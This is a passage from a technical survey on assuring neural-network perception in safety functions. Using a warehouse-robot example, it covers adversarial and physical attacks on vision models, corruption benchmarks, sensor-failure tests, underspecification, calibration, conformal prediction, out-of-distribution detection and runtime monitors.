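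### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The last column of the table matters for a safety function because most of the function's inputs are not under attack. The defended ImageNet networks classify 46.7% of attacked images correctly on average. If an undefended network failed on every attacked image, the defended one would make fewer errors overall only when attackers disturbed more than about 15% of all images. If similar figures held for the warehouse robot and nobody attacked it, adversarial training would make it miss more people.

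Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it can be inherent in the task. A simplified version of their argument has one strong feature that gives the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 independent weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but without the attack it is about 5 percentage points less accurate than one that uses the average of the weak features.

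Other researchers hold that better training can reconcile robustness with ordinary accuracy. The average ordinary accuracy of the defended ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those from 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, though newer architectures may explain part of the gain. In Bunzel's comparison, no defended network beats its undefended counterpart by more than 0.4 percentage points.

### Stickers on road signs

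Attackers can rarely edit the pixels inside someone else's camera, so researchers have also tested printed disturbances. RP2, an attack from 2018, used stickers to hide road signs from recognition networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether RP2 and later attacks work on commercially available cars.

Researchers first rebuilt three published attacks and confirmed success rates of 60.5% to 98.7% on research networks. They then tested attacks meant to prevent cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. In the other two, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported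 for attacks on networks the attacker had not seen.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they store it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign in 12% of approaches. The same memory makes false signs easier to plant, because a 10% chance of a false detection at each of those 20 moments gives an 88% chance of at least one.

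The same calculation applies to accidental errors. If the warehouse robot kept braking for a second after any detection, a few scattered misses would no longer be dangerous, but a single false detection would stop it. If a smeared lens caused many misses in a row, the benefit would be smaller than in the example.

### Noise, blur and weather

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, became the template for tests of ordinary disturbances. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. A safety team can use this design to support a conditional claim, for example that the miss rate stays below a set limit when blur is below a stated strength.

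In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, with 49 kinds of disturbance. Mild glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered accuracy on 869 general questions by an average of 8.1 percentage points across nine of the models, while strong darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points. Most mild disturbances lowered accuracy by a point or less, but the worst setting lowered each model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. One model fell from 88.4% to 54.5%, compared with the 40% of questions it could answer with no image. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

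An engineer who ranks disturbances by how bad the image looks to a person would therefore test the wrong ones. Any limit on the strength of a disturbance also needs separate evidence, because errors do not always increase with strength.

Similar collections exist for driving. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which contain disturbed data from laser scanners (LiDAR), and Robo3D, which also includes sensor failures. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), weather reduces contrast and adds noise in camera images, and it scatters laser light, which makes LiDAR data sparse and unstable. Radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes.

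These differences are a reason to combine sensors, but a network can combine them in a way that cancels the benefit. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) switched off the LiDAR input of three detectors that merge camera and LiDAR data into one map of the surroundings. The detectors' mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, fell to 0.0 although every camera still worked. Losing the camera input lowered the score less. During training, the detectors had become so dependent on LiDAR that they could not detect objects usably from camera data alone.

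Zhang and colleagues added a separate camera pathway and trained it first. They then trained the whole detector with camera input missing in a quarter of the examples and LiDAR input missing in another quarter. The detector then scored up to 34.7 without LiDAR. For the warehouse robot, this is a reason to let the camera network and the laser scanner apply the brakes independently. If one network merged both inputs, the robot might still lose its protection when one sensor failed.

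### The same disturbances on a moving car

Most of these tests use recorded data, so a wrong output does not affect the next image. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and LiDAR disturbances to recordings, then injected those that ran fast enough into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with parked vehicles. In the camera tests, a neural network turned images directly into steering commands, while the LiDAR tests used a conventional program that groups laser points by their geometry.

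| Disturbance | Average effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: glass blur | Squared steering error of 0.23 | Steered too sharply at the three highest of five strengths |
| Camera: artificial raindrops | Squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three strengths |
| LiDAR: random loss of points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest strength |

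For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. On the road, a small steering error changes the next camera image, so errors can build up. In the LiDAR tests, parked cars vanished for a few frames and reappeared, which barely affects an average but can lead to a collision. The LiDAR program's failures also show that components that are not learned can be sensitive to disturbance.

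The road tests may have missed failures at lower strengths, because the team started each disturbance at its highest strength and tried weaker versions only if the car failed. This procedure assumes that any car passing at the highest strength would also pass at lower ones. On the recordings, however, error rose steadily with strength for only about three quarters of the camera disturbances, and a few, such as artificial lightning, caused the most error at medium strength.

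Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained the steering network further, adding one disturbed copy of each original image. They then test-drove both networks three times in each of four conditions: real mud on the windscreen, low sun, raindrops and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original only one. By the test-count formula, 12 successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 22% at 95% confidence. Training and testing took place on the same street. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, because no third network received the same amount of extra training on undisturbed images.

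The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest strength but failed in all three runs with real ones. The route with real raindrops was longer, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a safety team that relied only on the artificial test would have approved a network that could not drive with real raindrops on the windscreen.

### New photographs and new places

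Inputs can also be unfamiliar without being disturbed. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were more than ten percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. Some of this drop may come from harder photographs, since no one can repeat every choice the original collectors made.

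Networks now learn from far larger image collections before they are adapted to a task. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several such networks by training a simple classifier on top of each, using ImageNet. The comparison includes two harder test sets. ObjectNet varies viewpoints and backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network of the 2010s, consistently misclassified.

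| Network | ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 81.7% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 86.9% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 89.0% |

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that people recognise about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so the best of these networks is almost as accurate as people are. On the re-collected photographs, the four networks still lose 7 to 10 points. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by about one point on ImageNet but by more than 12 on ObjectNet, so testing on familiar images can miss most of the difference between two networks.

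WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, collects shifts that arose in actual use. In one of its tasks, a network learns to detect tumours in images from some hospitals and is then tested on images from another. The robot's makers could likewise train on images from some warehouses and test in others. This would be direct evidence for a claim about new sites, but the number of sites limits its strength. If the robot performs acceptably in ten randomly chosen warehouses, up to 26% of such warehouses could still be unsuitable at 95% confidence, even with a million images per test.

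### What an average hides

Suppose the robot's developers compare two networks on 10,000 images, each showing a person near the robot. Of these, 9,500 come from day shifts and 500 from night shifts. Each network detects 99% of the people.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed by day | 95 of 9,500 (1.0%) | 20 of 9,500 (0.2%) |
| People missed at night | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
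| People missed overall | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) |

Average accuracy gives the developers no reason to prefer either network. But network B is 16 times as likely as network A to miss a person who works only at night. If the company expands the night shift until half of all encounters happen at night, network A still misses 1% of people, while network B misses 8%.

Average accuracy before and after a disturbance can also hide new errors when corrections elsewhere offset them. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the fall in accuracy equals the share of images that change from right to wrong, minus the share that change from wrong to right. If rain changes 5% of images from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, even though the network newly misses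 people in one image out of twenty. Developers can see this only if they keep the results for each image.

### Whether robustness carries over

The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to one disturbance implies robustness to others. If it did, a safety case would be much simpler. Even among worst-case attacks, a defence against one kind of change gives limited protection against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten defended CIFAR-10 networks when it takes the worst result over several ways of measuring the size of a change.

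Training a model to resist attacks may not help it with difficult but natural images. Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP that had received adversarial training. These versions scored about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet, but worse on ImageNet-A (34.2%) and on photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck to them (31.6%). SigLIP 2, a family of models trained on different data and with a different loss function, did best overall. The comparison does not support the claim that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar scenes, but it also does not isolate the effect of that training, because the groups differ in size and design as well.

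Training on artificial versions of ordinary disturbances has produced better results. In the experiment with the Passat, it helped the network handle real mud and sun, and the retrained network also stayed about 14% closer to the reference path in good conditions. Training on milder disturbances therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy as adversarial training does.

Artificial disturbances can also help testers choose what to test physically. Wei and colleagues disturbed 1,000 images digitally and recorded how 44 classifiers responded. They then compared the results with those for photographs of the same images on screens and in print. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images that looked riskiest in the digital test contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those in print. A random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the failures. However, a team that tested only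 the images that looked riskiest would still miss about a third of the failures on screens and more than half of those in print.

### Attacks and accidents

Functional safety engineers have traditionally left deliberate attacks to security engineers. IEC 61508 calls for a separate security analysis when the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. The Bureau of Indian Standards text links safety and security more closely by listing adversarial and malicious inputs, along with changes in the environment, among the risk factors of AI systems.

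The argument for using attacks in safety work is that they find weak spots that accidents could also reach. The mathematics of randomized smoothing shows when this is plausible. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At a distance of 1.16, noise with σ = 0.5 causes an error 1% of the time, but noise half as strong causes one about once in 600,000 images. If an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.1, noise with σ = 0.04, about ten brightness steps, causes an error in 0.6% of images. With a flat boundary, a nearby error therefore means that ordinary noise can cause errors too. But real boundaries are not flat, and random noise may almost never hit a small pocket of errors that an optimiser can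 find.

The link between attacks and accidents is stronger for disturbances that can be produced without an optimiser. Someone may put a misleading label on an object to deceive a network, or a worker may happen to carry a carton with a picture of a pallet on it. The input is the same in both cases, so a test on such images covers both the attack and the accident.

Pixel-level attacks matter to the robot's safety case in two situations. One is when somebody could plausibly carry them out, which is more likely on a public street than in a locked warehouse. The other is when the developers claim that no change below a certain size alters the output, because a single attack can disprove this. The attacks' success rate is of little use for estimating how often the robot will miss people in ordinary operation, because it measures how well a search finds harmful changes rather than how often anything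 happens in the warehouse.

### Disturbances that nobody listed

Every benchmark contains only the shifts that its authors thought of and could produce. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of disturbed driving videos, contains ten scenarios from two recording sessions, all filmed with a single forward-facing camera. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), which hides parts of camera, LiDAR and radar data in controlled ways, notes that very few driving datasets allow repeatable disturbances across several sensors. The 15 disturbances in ImageNet-C do not include changes such as a person using a wheelchair or wearing a grey coat instead of an orange vest.

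The average score over such a list is not a failure rate either. Adding five more kinds of noise to a benchmark would change every network's average, even if operating conditions stayed the same. A plain average also counts dust on the lens and snow equally, although in an indoor warehouse dust may occur daily and snow may never occur. Estimating a failure rate would require weighting each result by how often the disturbance occurs in operation, as with tests that have added rare events.

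The developers can make a more suitable list by studying the site. They can record dirt, glare and vibration over several months, ask the workers what goes wrong, and reproduce those conditions with people or dummies in front of a moving robot. Their claim would then cover specific disturbances, up to specified strengths, in a specific building. If a supplier later introduced reflective packaging that nobody had tested, the results would not show how the robot responds to it, even if the robot had passed many tests with dusty images.

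## Experiments on predictability and knowing when a model is wrong

No list of disturbances is complete, so a safety case also depends on how well engineers can predict a network's behaviour on untested inputs. Experiments on this examine whether the same input always gives the same output, whether equally accurate networks behave alike, and whether a network's confidence falls when its answers are wrong.

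### Repeating the same input

The rounding errors that complicate formal proofs depend on the order of additions, so a trained network can give slightly different scores for the same input if that order changes. This rarely affects the answer, but it can when the scores for "person near" and "clear" are almost equal.

The effect is easy to see in language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input for the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment from September 2025 with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers gave it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From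 the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab showed that the rounding varies mainly because of batch size, the number of users' requests that a server handles together. The server's software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. A common earlier explanation was that a graphics processor splits each sum among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. This is not the main cause, because the model's calculations give identical results whenever the server processes an identical set of requests.

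The researchers rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after they improved one operation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version by the developers of the SGLang server software. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes instead that the server generate text as usual, periodically recalculate the latest tokens in a fixed way, and roll back if the results differ.

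Higher numerical precision also helps make LLM results reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy hardly varied between them with 32-bit numbers but varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit format.

The warehouse robot can avoid most of this variation because its network can process one frame at a time on one type of processor. If engineers also fix the software versions and the order of additions, they can replay a recorded frame after an accident and get the same output as the robot did, which helps them find the cause of a systematic failure. However, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that a repeatable model can still be wrong.

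Test results can vary for reasons outside the network too. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), five runs of one simulated drive with the same settings produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, when the physics simulation diverged. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robot arm with a learned controller succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in 2 of 10 when the researchers tested the same controller again six days later. If the underlying success rate had not changed, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, so ten attempts are too few to show whether anything had changed.

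### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined what happens when only such arbitrary details change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under other conditions.

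For example, suppose a simple detector scores an image as a × vest + b × outline, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score should be 1 for a person and 0 for an empty aisle. If everyone in the training images wears an orange vest, any values with a + b = 1 fit the data perfectly, so the detector may rely on the vest alone, the outline alone, or any mixture of the two. A visitor without a vest gets a score of b, which depends on an arbitrary detail of training because the data don't determine it.

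D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies differed only in the last stage of training. After confirming that the copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, they ran stress tests. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

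| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (unusual views and backgrounds) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, pixelating the images increased the spread in accuracy between copies more than twentyfold. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on disturbed ones. If the disturbance alone caused the errors, all copies should have lost about the same amount of accuracy.

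The spread of scores on ObjectNet is small, but models with similar scores can make different errors. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since two networks that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers.

A medical example in the same paper is closer to a safety function. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values of the last stage. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical relationships between confidence and accuracy on the four camera types in the training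 data but very different ones on the new type, so a hospital that tested them only with the first four types would have missed this difference.

Later experiments confirm the pattern in other fields. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model to audiobook recordings six times, each with a different seed. The error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of more varied speech. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. Training on a larger and more varied set of speech reduced but did not remove the seed's influence on differences between groups of speakers.

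Formal guarantees can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then tried to prove local robustness for 100 images per network. At one disturbance size, they succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

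A developer could keep the network with the most proofs, since each proof is valid however the network was produced, but Le and Cao object that the advantage may not extend to other images. They split the 100 images into halves and compared the number of proofs in each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for digits, but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars at some sizes of disturbance.

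The count of failure-free tests must therefore restart after retraining, even if only the seed has changed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds that differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging method is better than another.

Developers can also use the variation by running several networks, called an ensemble, and comparing their answers. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, but agreement is less informative because all the networks may have learned to rely on the vest.

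### Calibration

An image classifier gives each class a score, and software usually converts these scores into numbers that add up to 1. Engineers often treat the largest number as the classifier's confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. If bin b contains n_b of the N answers, then

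ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

For example, suppose the robot's network classifies 1,000 images.

| Average confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 776 | 97% | 2 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 3.1 percentage points, but the top bin contains 24 errors, three times the 8 expected from its confidence. A robot that slowed down only when confidence was low would not slow down for any of these errors.

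Good calibration is also not enough to identify individual errors. The network in the example is right 91.1% of the time. If it reported 91.1% confidence for every image, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to slow down. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that the ECE can depend on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. They also use the Brier score, which needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

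After training, engineers can correct a model's overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's class scores by a constant T. With two classes whose scores differ by 4.6, the confidence is 99%. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 2.3 and the confidence to 91%, without changing the predicted class. Engineers choose T on a separate set of labelled images, so the correction fits the conditions in which those images were taken.

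### Calibration when conditions change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well under the original conditions but often failed after even a moderate shift, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier. They used satellite and aerial images with added disturbances such as artificial cloud. On two sets of colour images, encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.3 points in clear conditions, about the same as general-purpose encoders. Under heavy cloud, their ECE rose to 44 points, compared with 25 for the general-purpose encoders. At the highest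 cloud level, the networks' average accuracy was 15%, yet a rule that rejected low-confidence answers would have accepted nearly all their answers.

Such thick cloud may hide the information a network needs to answer correctly. The network cannot be accurate in that case, but its confidence could still fall, as a safety function would need. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem. A Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions.

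Roschewitz and colleagues found more encouraging results. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in real use, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles improved calibration before and after the shift. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, including a few unrelated images when fitting the correction helped, but improving calibration after a shift often worsened it in the original conditions.

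The two studies' findings on ensembles conflict, perhaps because the ensembles were built differently and tested under different shifts. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only the part on top, so if cloud removed information inside the encoder, every member of the ensemble lost it.

New training methods can reduce calibration error considerably. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on photographs had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55 points on sketches, and a new loss function often brought it below 15. An average gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for engineers to take 99% confidence to mean one error in a hundred.

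### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses labelled examples to put a margin around a network's output. It does not require the network to be calibrated.

Suppose the robot's network estimates the distance to each person. Engineers record 999 encounters, measure the true distances, and rank the network's overestimates from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 0.6 metres, they make the robot brake at an estimated distance of 5.6 metres instead of 5. When the next encounter is added to the ranking, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and it exceeds 0.6 metres only if it is among the ten largest. The margin is therefore sufficient with a probability of at least 99%.

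The proof assumes that the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally probable. It assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a very poor one, though the margin must be wider. But if the engineers record the encounters in summer and the robot works through the winter, a new encounter is not exchangeable with the recorded ones. The guarantee can then weaken by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of encounters in the two seasons.

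The 99% is also an average over all encounters. If 1% of encounters occur at night, the margin could be too small in every one of them without violating the guarantee. The method does not limit the size of the remaining errors either. If the network misses a person and measures the distance to the wall 7 metres behind them, that encounter counts towards the permitted 1%.

Stricter guarantees need more data. To guarantee a failure probability of at most α, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 labelled encounters. The robot's target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter therefore requires about 20 million, which is comparable to the 60 million needed to demonstrate the target by direct testing.

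### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Benchmarks often report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. This probability is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the test uses. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates "near" cases, which resemble the training images, from "far" cases, such as close-ups of textures for a network that recognises objects. Detectors generally do much better on far cases. In the warehouse, a visitor in a grey coat would be a near case. *Trust Issues* (2020), an earlier study of medical records, also found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify unfamiliar cases.

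Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector raises about 51 alarms per 1,000 inputs, of which about 50 are false.

The network can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. It may correctly detect the visitor in the grey coat but miss a worker in an orange vest who looks much like those in the training images. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise an alarm for the visitor and not for the worker.

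### Runtime monitors and remaining errors

A runtime monitor checks a component during operation and triggers a safe response, such as stopping a robot. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes monitors that check inputs, outputs or internal states, but all of these monitors miss some problems.

| What the monitor watches | Example in the warehouse | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The image is too dark or the lens is dirty | A missed person in a clear, ordinary image |
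| Outputs | A person disappears between two frames | A person whom the network never detected |
| Internal states | The values inside the network differ from those for training images | An error with ordinary internal values |

The experiments with satellite images give a reason for caution about monitoring internal states. Under disturbance, the internal representations of the encoders trained on such imagery changed less than those of the general-purpose encoders, but lost just as much useful information. A monitor looking for unusual internal values would have had less to detect.

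The basic calculation for any monitor is

remaining error rate = probability of an error × probability that the monitor misses it

Suppose the robot's network is wrong in 1% of encounters and the monitor catches 95% of those errors. In 10,000 encounters, the network makes 100 errors and the monitor misses 5. The monitor therefore reduces the rate of uncaught errors from 1% to 0.05%, a factor of twenty.

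The monitor also raises false alarms. If it does so in 2% of the 9,900 encounters that the network handles correctly, it causes 198 unnecessary stops, or about one every two and a half hours at 20 encounters an hour. A higher alarm threshold would reduce this number, but the monitor would miss more errors. Even with the monitor, there would be one undetected error per 100 hours. If every such error is dangerous, that is 10,000 times the robot's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

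The alarm must also come in time. If the monitor takes an extra half second to compare several frames, the robot and a person walking towards it come 1.8 metres closer before braking starts. The designers would have to extend the safe limit from 5 to 6.8 metres.

The twentyfold reduction assumes that the monitor catches 95% of the errors that occur in operation. Suppose 60 of every 100 errors come from poor light, where the monitor catches 95%, and the other 40 involve unusual clothing, where the network's confidence is high and the monitor catches only 10%. The monitor catches 57 + 4 = 61 errors and misses 39, so the remaining error rate is 0.39%, almost eight times the calculated 0.05%. If the monitor misses every input that the network gets wrong, the error rate stays at 1%. Such common-cause failures are most likely when the monitor uses the network's own confidence or is trained on the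 same data.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor that checks a pedestrian detector's outputs in a driving simulator. The rule was that the detector must detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6% per run at 95% confidence.

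There were only 31 failures, so the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The researchers also defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high detection rate more likely. The detection rate comes from difficult runs and the false-alarm rate from ordinary ones, so the two should not be combined.

In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it contains the true positions of all pedestrians. A car on the road could not rely on the detector's own labels and would need another source of information, such as a laser scanner.

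Testing a monitor requires errors from the component it protects. By the same formula as for failure-free tests, a monitor must catch 59 out of 59 errors to support a detection rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence. Collecting 59 errors takes about 5,900 encounters if the robot's network is wrong in 1% of them, and about 5.9 million if it is wrong in one in 100,000. Engineers can produce errors faster by altering the input images, but the monitor may be better at catching those errors than the ones that occur in the warehouse.

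### Estimates for the current situation

A system can use its past performance in similar conditions instead of judging each output. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and estimate performance separately for each. They tested the method on a model that detects people and other objects in road images.

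| Situation | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25% |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, so the result for fog is 6/24. This prevents extreme conclusions from very little data. For example, the detector missed the only truck in the test set on a foggy night, but the estimated detection rate for such trucks is 33% instead of zero, with high uncertainty. An ordinary 95% interval for the detection rate of people in fog runs from about 8% to 45%, still well below the overall 65%. This interval treats the 22 people as independent, although several may have appeared in the same image.

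The method depends on recognising the situation correctly. If the system estimates an 80% probability of rain, it counts a new result as 0.8 of an observation for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. Herd and colleagues simulated mistakes by assigning some results from clear days to foggy dawns. Because there was little real data on fog, even a few misplaced results made the estimate visibly too optimistic.

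In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine more kinds of information for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could contribute to it. They then build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables it depends on. The variables cover the training data, the tests, the detector's uncertainty and the surroundings. During operation, the car enters the current weather, road type and speed, and the network calculates a confidence score.

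The researchers demonstrated this in a simulator with changing weather. Experts usually supply the first probability tables, which engineers can later refine with data. A score of 0.95 is therefore partly expert judgement at first, and it becomes evidence about the detector only when someone checks such scores against how often the detector is right. For the warehouse robot, a score based on light and dust could justify driving more slowly in a dark aisle, but it would be the same for two people in that aisle even if the network detected one and missed the other.

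## Experiments on explanations

An explanation concerns a single output, unlike a confidence score for a whole aisle. It is meant to show which parts of the image, or which steps of the calculation, led to that output. Explanations have four possible uses in functional safety, each with different requirements.

| Use | What the explanation has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Point engineers to a wrong cue that tests have not exposed |
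| Convincing an assessor | Support a claim about the network, even if the developer chose the examples |
| Helping an operator intervene | Lead people to reject wrong outputs and keep right ones, in the time available |
| Reconstructing an accident | Identify what caused one recorded output |

### Two ways to compute an explanation

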